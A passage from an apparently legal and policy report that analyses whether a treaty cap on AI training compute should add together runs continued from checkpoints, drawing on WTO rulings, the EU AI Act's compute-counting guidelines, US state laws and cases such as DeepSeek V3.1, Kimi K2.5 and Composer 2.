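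The charge applied whether the parts arrived together or in many shipments, at different times and from different countries. It even covered parts that the carmaker bought inside China from an independent importer, although the carmaker could deduct the duty the importer had already paid. Parts not used in the model within a year went back to the 10 per cent rate.

China said it was looking at "substance over form" and preventing importers from circumventing the tariff on cars. It relied on an international customs rule under which an unassembled article counts as the complete article if it has that article's essential character. The European Communities, the United States and Canada replied that the thresholds pushed carmakers to buy Chinese parts.

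The panel and the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels, both ruled against China in 2008. An ordinary customs duty must become due when a product enters the country, and because it enters. China's charge became due after assembly and depended on which other parts the factory had used, so two identical parts from the same container could be charged at different rates. The Appellate Body called this an internal charge. Since it didn't apply to Chinese parts, it broke the same rule under which the European Community had lost its case in 1990. The result was the same even though Chinese law called the charge a duty, customs officers administered it, and China said its aim was to protect its tariffs. The panel also rejected China's separate defence based on preventing circumvention, and China didn't appeal that finding.

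The complainants had a fallback argument in case the charge was a customs duty. According to a case note from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, this argument led the panel to examine whether multiple shipments could count as one car. The panel rejected China's broad reading of the essential-character rule, which applies to goods "as presented" to customs, and found that the charge would also have breached China's tariff ceilings. The Appellate Body considered it unnecessary to rule on that finding, so it never decided whether customs officers may combine shipments that arrive separately.

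The appeal judges also reversed the panel's finding on complete kits, because the Chinese rules did not apply to importers who declared a kit at the border. The final ruling did not stop China from treating a full kit in a single shipment as a car.

The outcome depended largely on discrimination between foreign and domestic parts, which has no counterpart in a training limit. But the panel also noted that different car models can share 60 or 70 per cent of their parts, so nobody can identify at the border which car a part will end up in. A rule that joins runs faces a similar problem, because developers can make many models from one checkpoint. If the rule judged the January run by its later uses, the run's legality would depend on events that had not yet happened.

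The WTO's approach of judging goods by their condition at the moment of entry helps an accuser with the second run, though. When the June run begins, the parameters the developer loads are already the product of January's 6 × 10^23 FLOP. An inspector who counts that compute is judging the run as it is presented and doesn't need to predict what the developer will do next.

### Limits that look at results

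For farm exports, WTO members did agree on an anti-circumvention clause. In the Agreement on Agriculture, each government accepted product-by-product ceilings on the exports it may subsidise. Article 9 lists the subsidies the ceilings directly cover. Article 10.1 bars governments from applying any other export subsidy in a way that "results in, or which threatens to lead to, circumvention" of those commitments. The complainant doesn't have to prove the government's intent or wait for actual harm.

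In *US – FSC* (2000), the Appellate Body applied the clause to an American tax break. Exporters could shelter part of their export income in foreign sales corporations, subsidiaries that often did little business of their own. The tax break was available for farm products no matter how much the United States had already exported with subsidies. The Appellate Body held that this unlimited legal entitlement threatened to lead to circumvention of the American ceilings on subsidized exports, without finding that exports had passed them. By analogy, a state that passed a law giving every new subsidiary a fresh allowance of 10^24 FLOP for training the same model could be in breach before any developer used the allowance, if the treaty had such a clause and its limit applied to the model.

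Article 10.3 shifts the burden of proof. If a country exports more of a product than its ceiling allows and claims that the excess received no subsidy, it must prove that claim. *Canada – Dairy* illustrates this. In 1999 the Appellate Body ruled against a Canadian scheme that supplied cheap milk for export. Canada replaced it with a system in which farmers sold milk for export under private contracts, outside their quotas and below the regulated domestic price. New Zealand and the United States challenged the new system.

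The Appellate Body explained how the burden of proof is divided in the second of its two reports on whether Canada had complied, which WTO members adopted in January 2003. The complainants had to prove only that Canada's exports exceeded its ceilings. Canada then had to show that it had not subsidised the excess, and it failed to do so. Farmers were selling export milk for less than the industry's average total cost of production, which they could afford because they earned so much in the regulated domestic market. The Appellate Body treated this as a subsidy financed through government action, even though the export contracts were private.

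A training treaty could divide the burden of proof in the same way. An accuser would show that the FLOP along a chain of checkpoints add up to more than 10^24, and the developer's state would then have to show that the runs were independent. That is reasonable where the developer holds the code, logs and checkpoints. In the January and June example, the accuser could get its total from the reports that both states' inspectors had approved. The accused state would struggle to show independence, because the June run loaded the January run's parameters.

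But Article 10.3 works because nobody disputes what to add up. The farm ceilings apply to a year's exports of a product, so every shipment in the year counts. The Scher draft's limit applies to a single training run. Reversing the burden of proof would help an accuser show that the June run started from the January checkpoint, which the developer might well admit, but it wouldn't settle whether starting from a checkpoint makes the two runs one.

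### Duties can be refunded

Extending duties without proving intent is acceptable partly because officials can correct mistakes with money. American importers deposit estimated duties when goods arrive, and Commerce works out the final amount later. SteelOrbis' *US issues final AD results on wire rod from Mexico* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Commerce set Deacero's dumping margin at 14.67 per cent for rod sold between October 2023 and September 2024, down from a preliminary 15.97 per cent. If an importer deposited too much, the government refunds the difference with interest.

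A ruling two years after a training run comes too late to enforce the limit. If a government wrongly allows the June run, the developer gets a more capable model, and an order to delete it works only on copies that inspectors can find. If the government wrongly stops the run, the developer loses time and the use of its chips, but can still train the model later if it wins its case. This difference is a reason to count earlier FLOP when deciding whether to approve a run, even if the evidence is incomplete.

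It does not justify an equally low standard for finding a breach afterwards. Deacero had to pay the duty on thin rod that it would have paid on thick rod. Under the Scher draft, a developer found in breach risks having its hardware seized or bombed. A tribunal that borrowed the *Deacero* approach would let officials extend a rule to conduct just outside its words, without proof of intent, even though a refund could not reverse the consequences.

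## How AI laws add up training compute

The European Union and several American states already have rules for adding up the computation used to develop a model. These laws use the FLOP total to decide which developers must assess risks, publish documents or report accidents, and none of them prohibits training. A tribunal could therefore borrow their counting methods, but not the legal consequences they attach to a high total.

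### The EU's cumulative threshold

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

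That wording settles two points that the Scher draft leaves open, because it applies the threshold to a model rather than a run and makes the amount cumulative. If the developer in the two-run example used ten times as much compute, with 6 × 10^24 FLOP in January and the same in June, the model would pass the EU threshold although neither run would on its own.

According to Recital 111 of the Act, the total covers computation for activities meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by a model). Recitals are introductory statements that courts use to interpret an EU law, but they create no duties themselves. A developer who released the January model in April might argue that the June computation doesn't count because it came after deployment.

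The European Commission, the EU's executive, takes a broader view in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers must estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring the total for the model's entire life, including after release, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

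The European Commission approved its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025. It is unclear whether the Commission has revised them since. Their web page gives the same date and lists no later version, but a law firm's update from July 2026, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The one numerical criterion the update reports is unchanged.

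The 10^25 threshold may change before the counting method does. The Act lets the Commission amend the threshold as technology develops. Citing an internal note, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the year's priorities. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

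### What the Commission counts and leaves out

An annex to the guidelines contains the most detailed official counting rule in AI law, which defines two counts. For a model without systemic risk, "training compute" means only the computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, providers use the broader cumulative count, which as a general rule includes all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

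The broader count includes some computation that changes no parameters in the final model. If a provider generates 100 training samples and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, because the provider needed all of them to find the ten. The provider must also count the computation used to train any existing parameters it builds in, whether by merging models or starting from an existing one. In the two-run example, loading the January checkpoint would add January's FLOP to June's total, even if a different company had carried out the January run.

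The annex also lists computation that a provider may leave out:

- *Public synthetic data.* The computation used to generate it doesn't count, because the provider may be unable to tell it from other public text.
- *Diagnosis.* Testing a model, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, does not count if it does not improve the model.
- *Lessons learnt by people.* Failed experiments and exploratory research do not count when engineers take only ideas from them.
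- *Teachers and helpers.* The training of a parent model used in distillation does not count. Neither does the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

Excluding failed experiments makes sense for a limit on models, because no parameters or data pass from those experiments to the finished model. Excluding teacher models is harder to justify on that basis. A provider must count the compute spent generating private synthetic data but not the compute spent training the model that generated it, although the quality of the data depends on both.

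Providers may estimate training compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, but the Scher draft does not.

### The original developer and everyone else

The Commission treats a provider's later work on its own model very differently from work by outsiders. It interprets "model" broadly, because distillation, merging and similar techniques make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. A model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, or has someone else do on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle. Small experimental runs before the large one are not part of it.

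Under this approach, the provider can't create a new model by pausing, waiting three months, contracting a subsidiary to continue the training, or adding any amount of training. The law firm Orrick's commentary *EU Commission* (2025) emphasises that the compute test for creating a new model applies only to downstream actors, who modify a model that someone else provides.

When a downstream actor modifies a model, the Commission asks whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A modifier who exceeds that threshold becomes the provider of the modified model, with duties limited to the modification. If the original model already had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too.

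The threshold is a fraction, not a fixed number, because the computation needed to train on a given amount of text grows with the size of the model. Training on one trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 10 billion parameters and ten times as much for one with 100 billion. Under a fixed number, the same modification would count as minor for the smaller model and major for the larger one.

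Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The consequences of further training depend on who does it:

| Further training | Who does it | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | The original provider | Same model; the total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the presumption of systemic risk applies |
| 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | An unrelated company | Below a third of the original (2.67 × 10^24), so the company normally does not become a provider |
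| 3 × 10^24 FLOP | An unrelated company | Above a third, so the company becomes a provider; with the inherited FLOP the total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold |

The first two models in this table could be identical. The EU can treat them differently because its criterion allocates responsibility among companies, and a regulator may reasonably decide that a company that makes a small change to somebody else's model shouldn't have to write a risk assessment for the whole model. A treaty that limits how capable models become would not have this reason to distinguish them.

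The criterion also compares each modification with the original model and contains no instruction to add successive modifications together. Four companies could each in turn add 30 per cent of the original model's training compute without any of them passing one third, although the last model would have had 2.2 times the original compute. The Commission could still apply the broader test of significant change, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

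Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's figure, the Commission substitutes a third of a threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of the statutory 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other model, it is a third of the indicative 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The Commission generally considers a language model above 10^23 to be general-purpose. The lower value can be extremely strict. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier who knew this could use 3 × 10^24 before becoming a provider, about ninety times as much as one who did not. The modifier therefore gains nothing from missing records. That is a useful principle for a treaty, but this rule may penalize someone who had no way to obtain the records.

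### How American states define the total

California legislators tried twice to define which models to regulate. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047*, an analysis of the earlier bill, describes a covered model as one that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would also have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Below that level, the result would have remained a derivative of the original model, whose developer would have kept certain responsibilities for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

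The fine-tuning figure was 30 per cent of the main threshold, close to the one-third used by the EU. But the clause applied only if the starting model was already covered. Suppose a developer had done two runs of 6 × 10^25 on the same network. The first would not have produced a covered model, so the second would not have triggered the fine-tuning clause. The result would have been covered only if "trained" were read broadly enough to include both runs.

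California's second law, SB 53, avoids this problem by adding the stages together. It became law on 29 September 2025, according to *CA SB53*, an entry on the private bill-tracking service LegiScan. It defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations, but the total includes the original run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The two runs of 6 × 10^25 would together make a frontier model. Most of the law's duties fall only on large frontier developers, which PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a bill tracker's summary, describes as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

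Illinois uses nearly the same definition in SB 315. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties starting only in 2028. In the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315 Enrolled*, the total "shall include computing for the original training run" and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that "the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model (a large general-purpose model).

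The Illinois sentence is clear when one company does all the work, but less clear when several companies train the same model in turn. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, B fine-tunes it with 8 × 10^24, and C trains B's version with another 5 × 10^24. The sum is 1.03 × 10^26. Under a literal reading, C must count "the original training run", which was A's, and the modifications that "the developer" applied, which are C's own. This leaves out B's work and brings the total to 9.5 × 10^25, below the threshold. A court might well include B's work to avoid that result, since "include" suggests that the list is not complete.

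The definition of a frontier developer creates a second doubt, because it covers a person who trains a frontier model using computing power that meets the technical specification. If C made a tiny change to a model that already exceeded 10^26, it's debatable whether C has used that much computing power or only inherited the result. The question would affect few companies, because the heavier duties again apply only above $500 million in revenue.

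The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The bill did not add the original model's training compute to the distilled model's.

New York amended the act after it passed, and this report does not establish whether the distillation clause survived. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the amended version's effective date. The firm describes Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to California's and New York's, but this doesn't establish that New York also adopted California's definition of a model. The table below therefore covers only the 2025 bill, and anyone citing the distillation clause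 as enacted law should first check the amended text.

| Rule | Developer's own earlier runs | Another developer's runs | Synthetic data | Teacher's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 presumption, under the guidelines | Counted | Counted if the developer builds on the resulting parameters | Generation counted unless the data are public | Not counted |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not expressly added; separate fine-tuning test | Not expressly added; fine-tuning test applies if the starting model is covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
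| California SB 53 | Counted | Unclear | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 bill | Not expressly added | Not expressly added | Not mentioned | Not added, but the student may be covered because of its teacher |
| Illinois SB 315 | Counted | Original run probably counted; later changes by others unclear | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Both sides in a treaty dispute could use these laws. Under the Vienna Convention, one state's domestic statute would not bind other parties, but it is evidence of how lawmakers use the words. The accuser would point out that the EU, California and Illinois all add up training across stages, so a whole-model count is neither unusual nor unworkable. The accused state would answer that these legislators wrote "cumulative" or "shall include" because they didn't think "trained" was enough. This reply seems stronger where a treaty's drafters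 could have copied the statutes' wording and chose not to. Scher and colleagues published their draft in 2025, when the EU wording was already in force.

### Measuring and checking the total

A rule that adds runs together is useful only if somebody can check the sum. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting by default all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in deployed models, with exclusions only under clear criteria. The study's views are not the Commission's own. Under this default, anyone who wants to leave computation out has to justify it. If the rule instead listed the stages that count, a developer could keep computation out of the total by assigning it to a newly named stage.

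One way to measure training compute is the rule of thumb based on parameters and tokens. Another uses the hardware. The European Commission's version multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually achieve.

For the January run, the first method gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's worked example for an H100 uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50 per cent utilisation. At that rate the January run would need about 337,000 chip-hours, or roughly 156 chips running for 90 days. If the data centre's logs showed twice as many chip-hours, an inspector would know that the chips had been unusually inefficient or had done work the developer did not declare.

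Erben and colleagues discuss comparing the two measurements as one check, along with monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers. The comparison works well for detecting missing FLOP, but it would not show whether two declared runs belong together. A June run that starts from random parameters and one that starts from the January checkpoint can use the same chips for the same time on the same number of tokens. To tell them apart, an inspector needs the June run's starting parameters, or a record of them that the developer can't alter later.

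The same experts acknowledge that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified version of an old one. They suggest using compute thresholds to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for scrutiny, which is a more modest aim than tracking a fixed level of capability. By that standard, a threshold is already too low if tens of models are about to pass it.

### Whether the sum still tracks capability

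Adding up FLOP makes sense as long as a FLOP does roughly as much for the model at one stage as at another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, disputed that assumption in a 2025 article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Google DeepMind has a stake in the question because these thresholds regulate it, but the argument rests mostly on published results.

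When the EU drafted its Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to the article, and the total was a reasonable guide to capability. Developers have since relied more on reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches models to solve problems in steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 50 per cent on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Its reasoning model o1 scored 77 and 95 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of the computation used to pre-train GPT-4o. The comparison is partly guesswork, because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and o1 also uses more computation on each answer.

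In a second example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much computation as the base model's pre-training. An outside company could have carried out either of these upgrades and stayed below the EU's one-third threshold, despite the large gain in capability.

The article also objects that the usual sum leaves out some computation. The developer of phi-4, a small language model, used a stronger model to write training material, which took about a quarter as much computation as pre-training. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Training reward models also takes substantial computation. The EU counts the computation used to generate training data if the data are private, but not the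 computation used to train teachers and reward models.

The criticism is that the sum leaves out or undervalues part of what makes a model capable. Counting each run alone would leave out even more, so the criticism doesn't help a developer who wants runs counted separately. It does weaken the accuser's claim that 10^24 FLOP of mixed training always represents the same danger. A treaty could weight the stages differently, as the Scher draft already does crudely by setting its ceiling for post-training at a tenth of its ceiling for training in general.

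Epoch AI and its co-authors don't recommend abandoning compute thresholds, for much the same reasons that the treaty drafters chose FLOP. They see thresholds as a way to identify which models deserve scrutiny. Regulators can then evaluate those models directly.

### The cost of counting too much

That defence works for a law that imposes duties. If the EU's count is too inclusive and a harmless model passes 10^25 FLOP, its provider notifies the Commission and may argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue unless and until the Commission accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the provider has more testing and paperwork to do, and can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it doesn't comply.

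The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact justify this. The threshold is therefore an initial screen, and a model's classification can change whether its compute count is above or below it.

Under a prohibition, whether a developer has broken the law depends on the count. The Scher draft lets the Technical Body grant exceptions for certain uses, but a developer cannot defend a run above the limit by showing that the model turned out to be weak. A count that included too much compute would stop lawful research or, if made after training, lead to hardware being confiscated. States that feared this would have a reason to resist inspections. In Europe, by contrast, the developer of an over-counted model mainly loses time and money.

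The EU's 30 per cent margin of error would also make a breach harder to prove. Applied to the January and June total of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, it gives a range from 8.4 × 10^23 to 1.56 × 10^24, which includes totals both below and above the Scher limit. The estimate would have to exceed about 1.43 × 10^24 for the whole range to lie above the limit. A tribunal that relied on estimates this uncertain could agree that the two runs were one and still be unable to find a breach, unless the developer's logs supported a more exact figure.

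## Training continued from an earlier model

A tribunal has to know which computation it is measuring before a margin of error matters. When a developer resumes training from a checkpoint, the computation itself doesn't show whether the new training is part of the earlier run, because the chips perform the same operations after a crash, a planned break or a year in which the checkpoint sat on a disk. A law that treats those cases differently has to rely on what the developer planned, how much time passed and who controlled the work.

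### What a checkpoint restores

A full checkpoint stores everything a program needs to continue training from a given step: the parameters, running averages of recent corrections to them, the program's place in the data, and the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is. Apart from small rounding differences, the next step gives the same result whether the program takes it a second or a year later.

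Suppose three developers each train a 10-billion-parameter network on 20 trillion tokens. The first loses power halfway and resumes the next morning. The second plans two runs of 10 trillion tokens so that each stays below 10^24 FLOP. The third releases a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and decides a year later to train it on 10 trillion more. Each developer uses 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on one set of parameters, and with the same data and settings the three models would be practically the same.

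The training settings leave some evidence of the plan. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run so that the parameters settle. After 10 trillion tokens, a run planned for 20 trillion would still have a fairly high rate. A run planned for 10 trillion would have reached its lowest rate, and anyone extending it would probably raise the rate again. An inspector with the logs could therefore often tell a planned split from a late extension. But a developer who expected the inspection could deliberately lower the rate before the break, so a lowered rate would not prove that the extension was unplanned.

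Interruptions and changes of site are poor evidence that a new run has begun, because they are common in ordinary runs. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the research team at Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, describes a run that used graphics chips in three regions. Training continued through many partial or full outages of supporting services. The system also replaced faulty machines with spares and could load new code without restarting the job. If any of these events ended a run, this one would count as dozens.

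A long gap between training runs doesn't reduce what the earlier run contributed, and methods and data improve in the meantime, so FLOP used later tend to add more capability. If the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites applied fully to an existing network, 10^23 FLOP a year from now would add as much capability as 3 × 10^23 FLOP today. It probably applies only in part, because a developer can't freely redesign a network it has already trained. Even so, a rule that exempted later training because time had passed would exempt the FLOP that tend to be more effective.

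### Three models built on older ones

The Chinese company DeepSeek made its V3.1 model by training the original V3 checkpoint further on long documents. DeepSeek's model card lists two phases, of 630 billion and 209 billion tokens. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V3.1 Base*, a listing on a service that sells access to models, gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and 37 billion active parameters (those used on each token). By the usual rule of thumb, the original training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the extension about 1.9 × 10^23, or 6 per cent as much. The real figure for the extension is probably somewhat higher, because long documents take more computation per token and DeepSeek also post-trained the extended model.

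Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, went much further with Kimi K2.5. Its predecessor, K2, had 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes training on a further 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, then about 700 billion tokens of longer material. This added roughly 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, doubling the total. The team also trained the component that processes images on about a trillion tokens, but this took very few FLOP.

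Moonshot resumed from what its report calls a "near-end" K2 checkpoint, one saved shortly before pre-training finished. The Scher draft defines post-training as a run that comes after a model's pre-training, so Moonshot could argue that K2's pre-training was still under way at that checkpoint and the new training was more pre-training. The Kimi announcement calls the work "continued pretraining". This argument would hurt Moonshot, because the total would be nearly six times the 10^24 limit, but it could help the developer of a smaller model. A developer who resumed from such a checkpoint at 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP and added 3.9 × 10^23 would have a lawful pre-training total of 9.7 × 10^23, whereas the same addition to a finished model would be almost four times the post-training ceiling.

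In the third case, one company continued another's model. Cursor built Composer 2, a model for writing software, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but its launch post didn't mention this. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that it came out after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, then said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor would therefore have used about three times as much compute as went into the base. If "the base" means all the pre-training behind K2.5, about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, then Cursor added about 1.8 × 10^25. If it means only what Moonshot added to K2, Cursor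 added about 9 × 10^24. These estimates depend on a company's public remark, but both are far above the treaty limit even without the inherited FLOP.

Cursor first continued the pre-training, mostly on code, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning. On CursorBench, a test Cursor built from its own engineers' work, the score rose from 36.0 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, it rose from 47.3 to 61.7. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of software bugs, is less certain. Cursor measured 65.1 for the base model and 73.7 for Composer 2, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 for the base model.

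The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also describes an experiment relevant to whether the stages should be counted together. The team gave copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, small, medium and large amounts of continued pre-training. After a little fine-tuning, each copy went through an identical reinforcement-learning run. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards at the end of that run. The result therefore depended on how much FLOP had gone into the first stage, even though the second stage used the same amount each time. The evidence is only three points on one small model, but it fits the accuser's claim that a later run draws on the earlier one.

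### Plan, time and control in the three cases

DeepSeek and Moonshot each continued training from their own earlier model, and this common control is a reason to count the stages together. Neither the model card nor the K2.5 report shows that its developer had decided on the second stage before finishing the first. Under the tax tests that depend on a prior plan, an accuser would need internal documents to prove there was one.

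The stages of Composer 2's training are less closely connected. In a statement that Willison (2026) copied to his blog, Moonshot described Cursor's access to the model as part of "an authorized commercial partnership", which is a contract rather than common ownership. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor compared candidate base models on coding knowledge and other measures before choosing K2.5, which is good evidence that nobody had planned the second stage when Moonshot carried out the first. Yet the gap was short, as Moonshot dated its report 2 February 2026 and Cursor had launched Composer 2 by 20 March.

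Time and control therefore lead to opposite answers here, and neither is a good guide to how capable the resulting model is. Cursor's chips started from the same parameters that Moonshot's chips would have loaded. Control is better suited to deciding who is responsible for a breach. If Cursor's run broke the limit, the United States would be the state that failed to prevent it, and China would not become responsible merely because Moonshot had published the parameters.

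### Three rules give different answers

Drafters have proposed or adopted three thresholds for later training. The Scher draft caps each post-training run at 10^23 FLOP. A 2025 paper would count later training once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original. The EU's guidelines use a threshold of one third to determine when an outside company takes over responsibility for a modified model. These rules have different consequences, so the table compares only whether the added training passes each threshold. The last row is a hypothetical 10-billion-parameter network trained on 5 trillion tokens and later on 1 trillion more.

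| Model | FLOP inherited | FLOP added | Added as a share | Above 10^23? | Above 15%? | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 6% | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | about 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Composer 2 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 300% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small network | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 | 20% | No | Yes | No |

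All three cover Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2, but they give different results for DeepSeek-V3.1 and the small network. Those two are the cases where a rule on continued training would be needed, since there is no need to add runs together when the later one exceeds 10^24 FLOP by itself.

The fixed ceiling is stricter than the 15 per cent share for any model that took more than about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and looser for smaller models. For the one-third share, that threshold is 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A share allows more further training when the starting model used more compute. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, one third is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the Scher draft allows for a whole new model.

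Shares do track improvement better than a fixed ceiling. Under the scaling law that the 15 per cent proposal uses, adding 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP to a model of 3.3 × 10^24 lowers its prediction error by a little under 1 per cent, while adding the same amount to a model of 3 × 10^23 lowers it by about 7 per cent. A fixed ceiling treats these two additions alike. But the drafters of a prohibition worry about the level a model reaches, and a 1 per cent gain at the frontier may be more dangerous than a 7 per cent gain well behind it. A fixed ceiling suits that purpose better, although DeepSeek's figures show that a developer could easily get round it. The first extension phase took about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If DeepSeek had divided that phase in half, none of the three resulting runs would have passed 10^23.

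### The 15 per cent proposal

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives the best worked-out answer to that manoeuvre. It discusses a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could train a model to just below that figure, fine-tune it heavily on general data and never report it.

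Pistillo and Villalobos considered adding up all the computation, as the EU does, and thought it impractical. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used in pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than a million models at the time, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. A regulator has no reason to follow most of these. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the smallest amount of further training that produces a detectable improvement.

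Their derivation starts from test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In the data from a well-known 2022 study of scaling, known as Chinchilla, they put the random variation in loss at around 1 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident of a real improvement, they wanted a fall of about 2 per cent, twice the variation. In their version of the scaling law, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. The compute needed to bring loss down to 98 per cent of its old value is therefore

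0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original, an increase of 14.4 per cent. They round this up to 15.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the statistical choices. If the 1 per cent variation affects both measurements being compared, their difference varies by about 1.4 per cent. A developer would then need a fall of about 2.8 per cent to reach the same confidence, and the share would be about 21 per cent. More importantly, a detectable change in average prediction error isn't the same as a new ability. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that a new capability is hard to define, and cite work in which fine-tuning with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute greatly improved performance on particular tasks. Their law also describes more training of the same general kind, so it fits DeepSeek's extension and Moonshot's extra 15 trillion tokens much better than it fits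 reinforcement learning, where smaller shares have produced large gains.

The most useful provision of the treaty proposal counts fine-tuning once it passes 15 per cent of the original training "in one instance or in the aggregate". If a developer trains a network with 6 × 10^23 FLOP and then fine-tunes it in five runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, each run is exactly 15 per cent of the original, so a rule that assessed each run separately would count none of them. Together they are 75 per cent, so they count under the proposal, and the total of 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP passes the Scher limit. Because the baseline stays at the original model, the developer can't enlarge the allowance by treating each new version as the starting point. SALT II similarly used a fixed date for measuring missiles.

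The proposal lets developers slightly exceed the limit. A developer could train a model with 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, then add 14 per cent more, and the counted total would stay below the limit even though the model had used 1.13 × 10^24 FLOP. This hardly matters for a reporting duty, but under a prohibition developers would soon treat 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP as the real limit.

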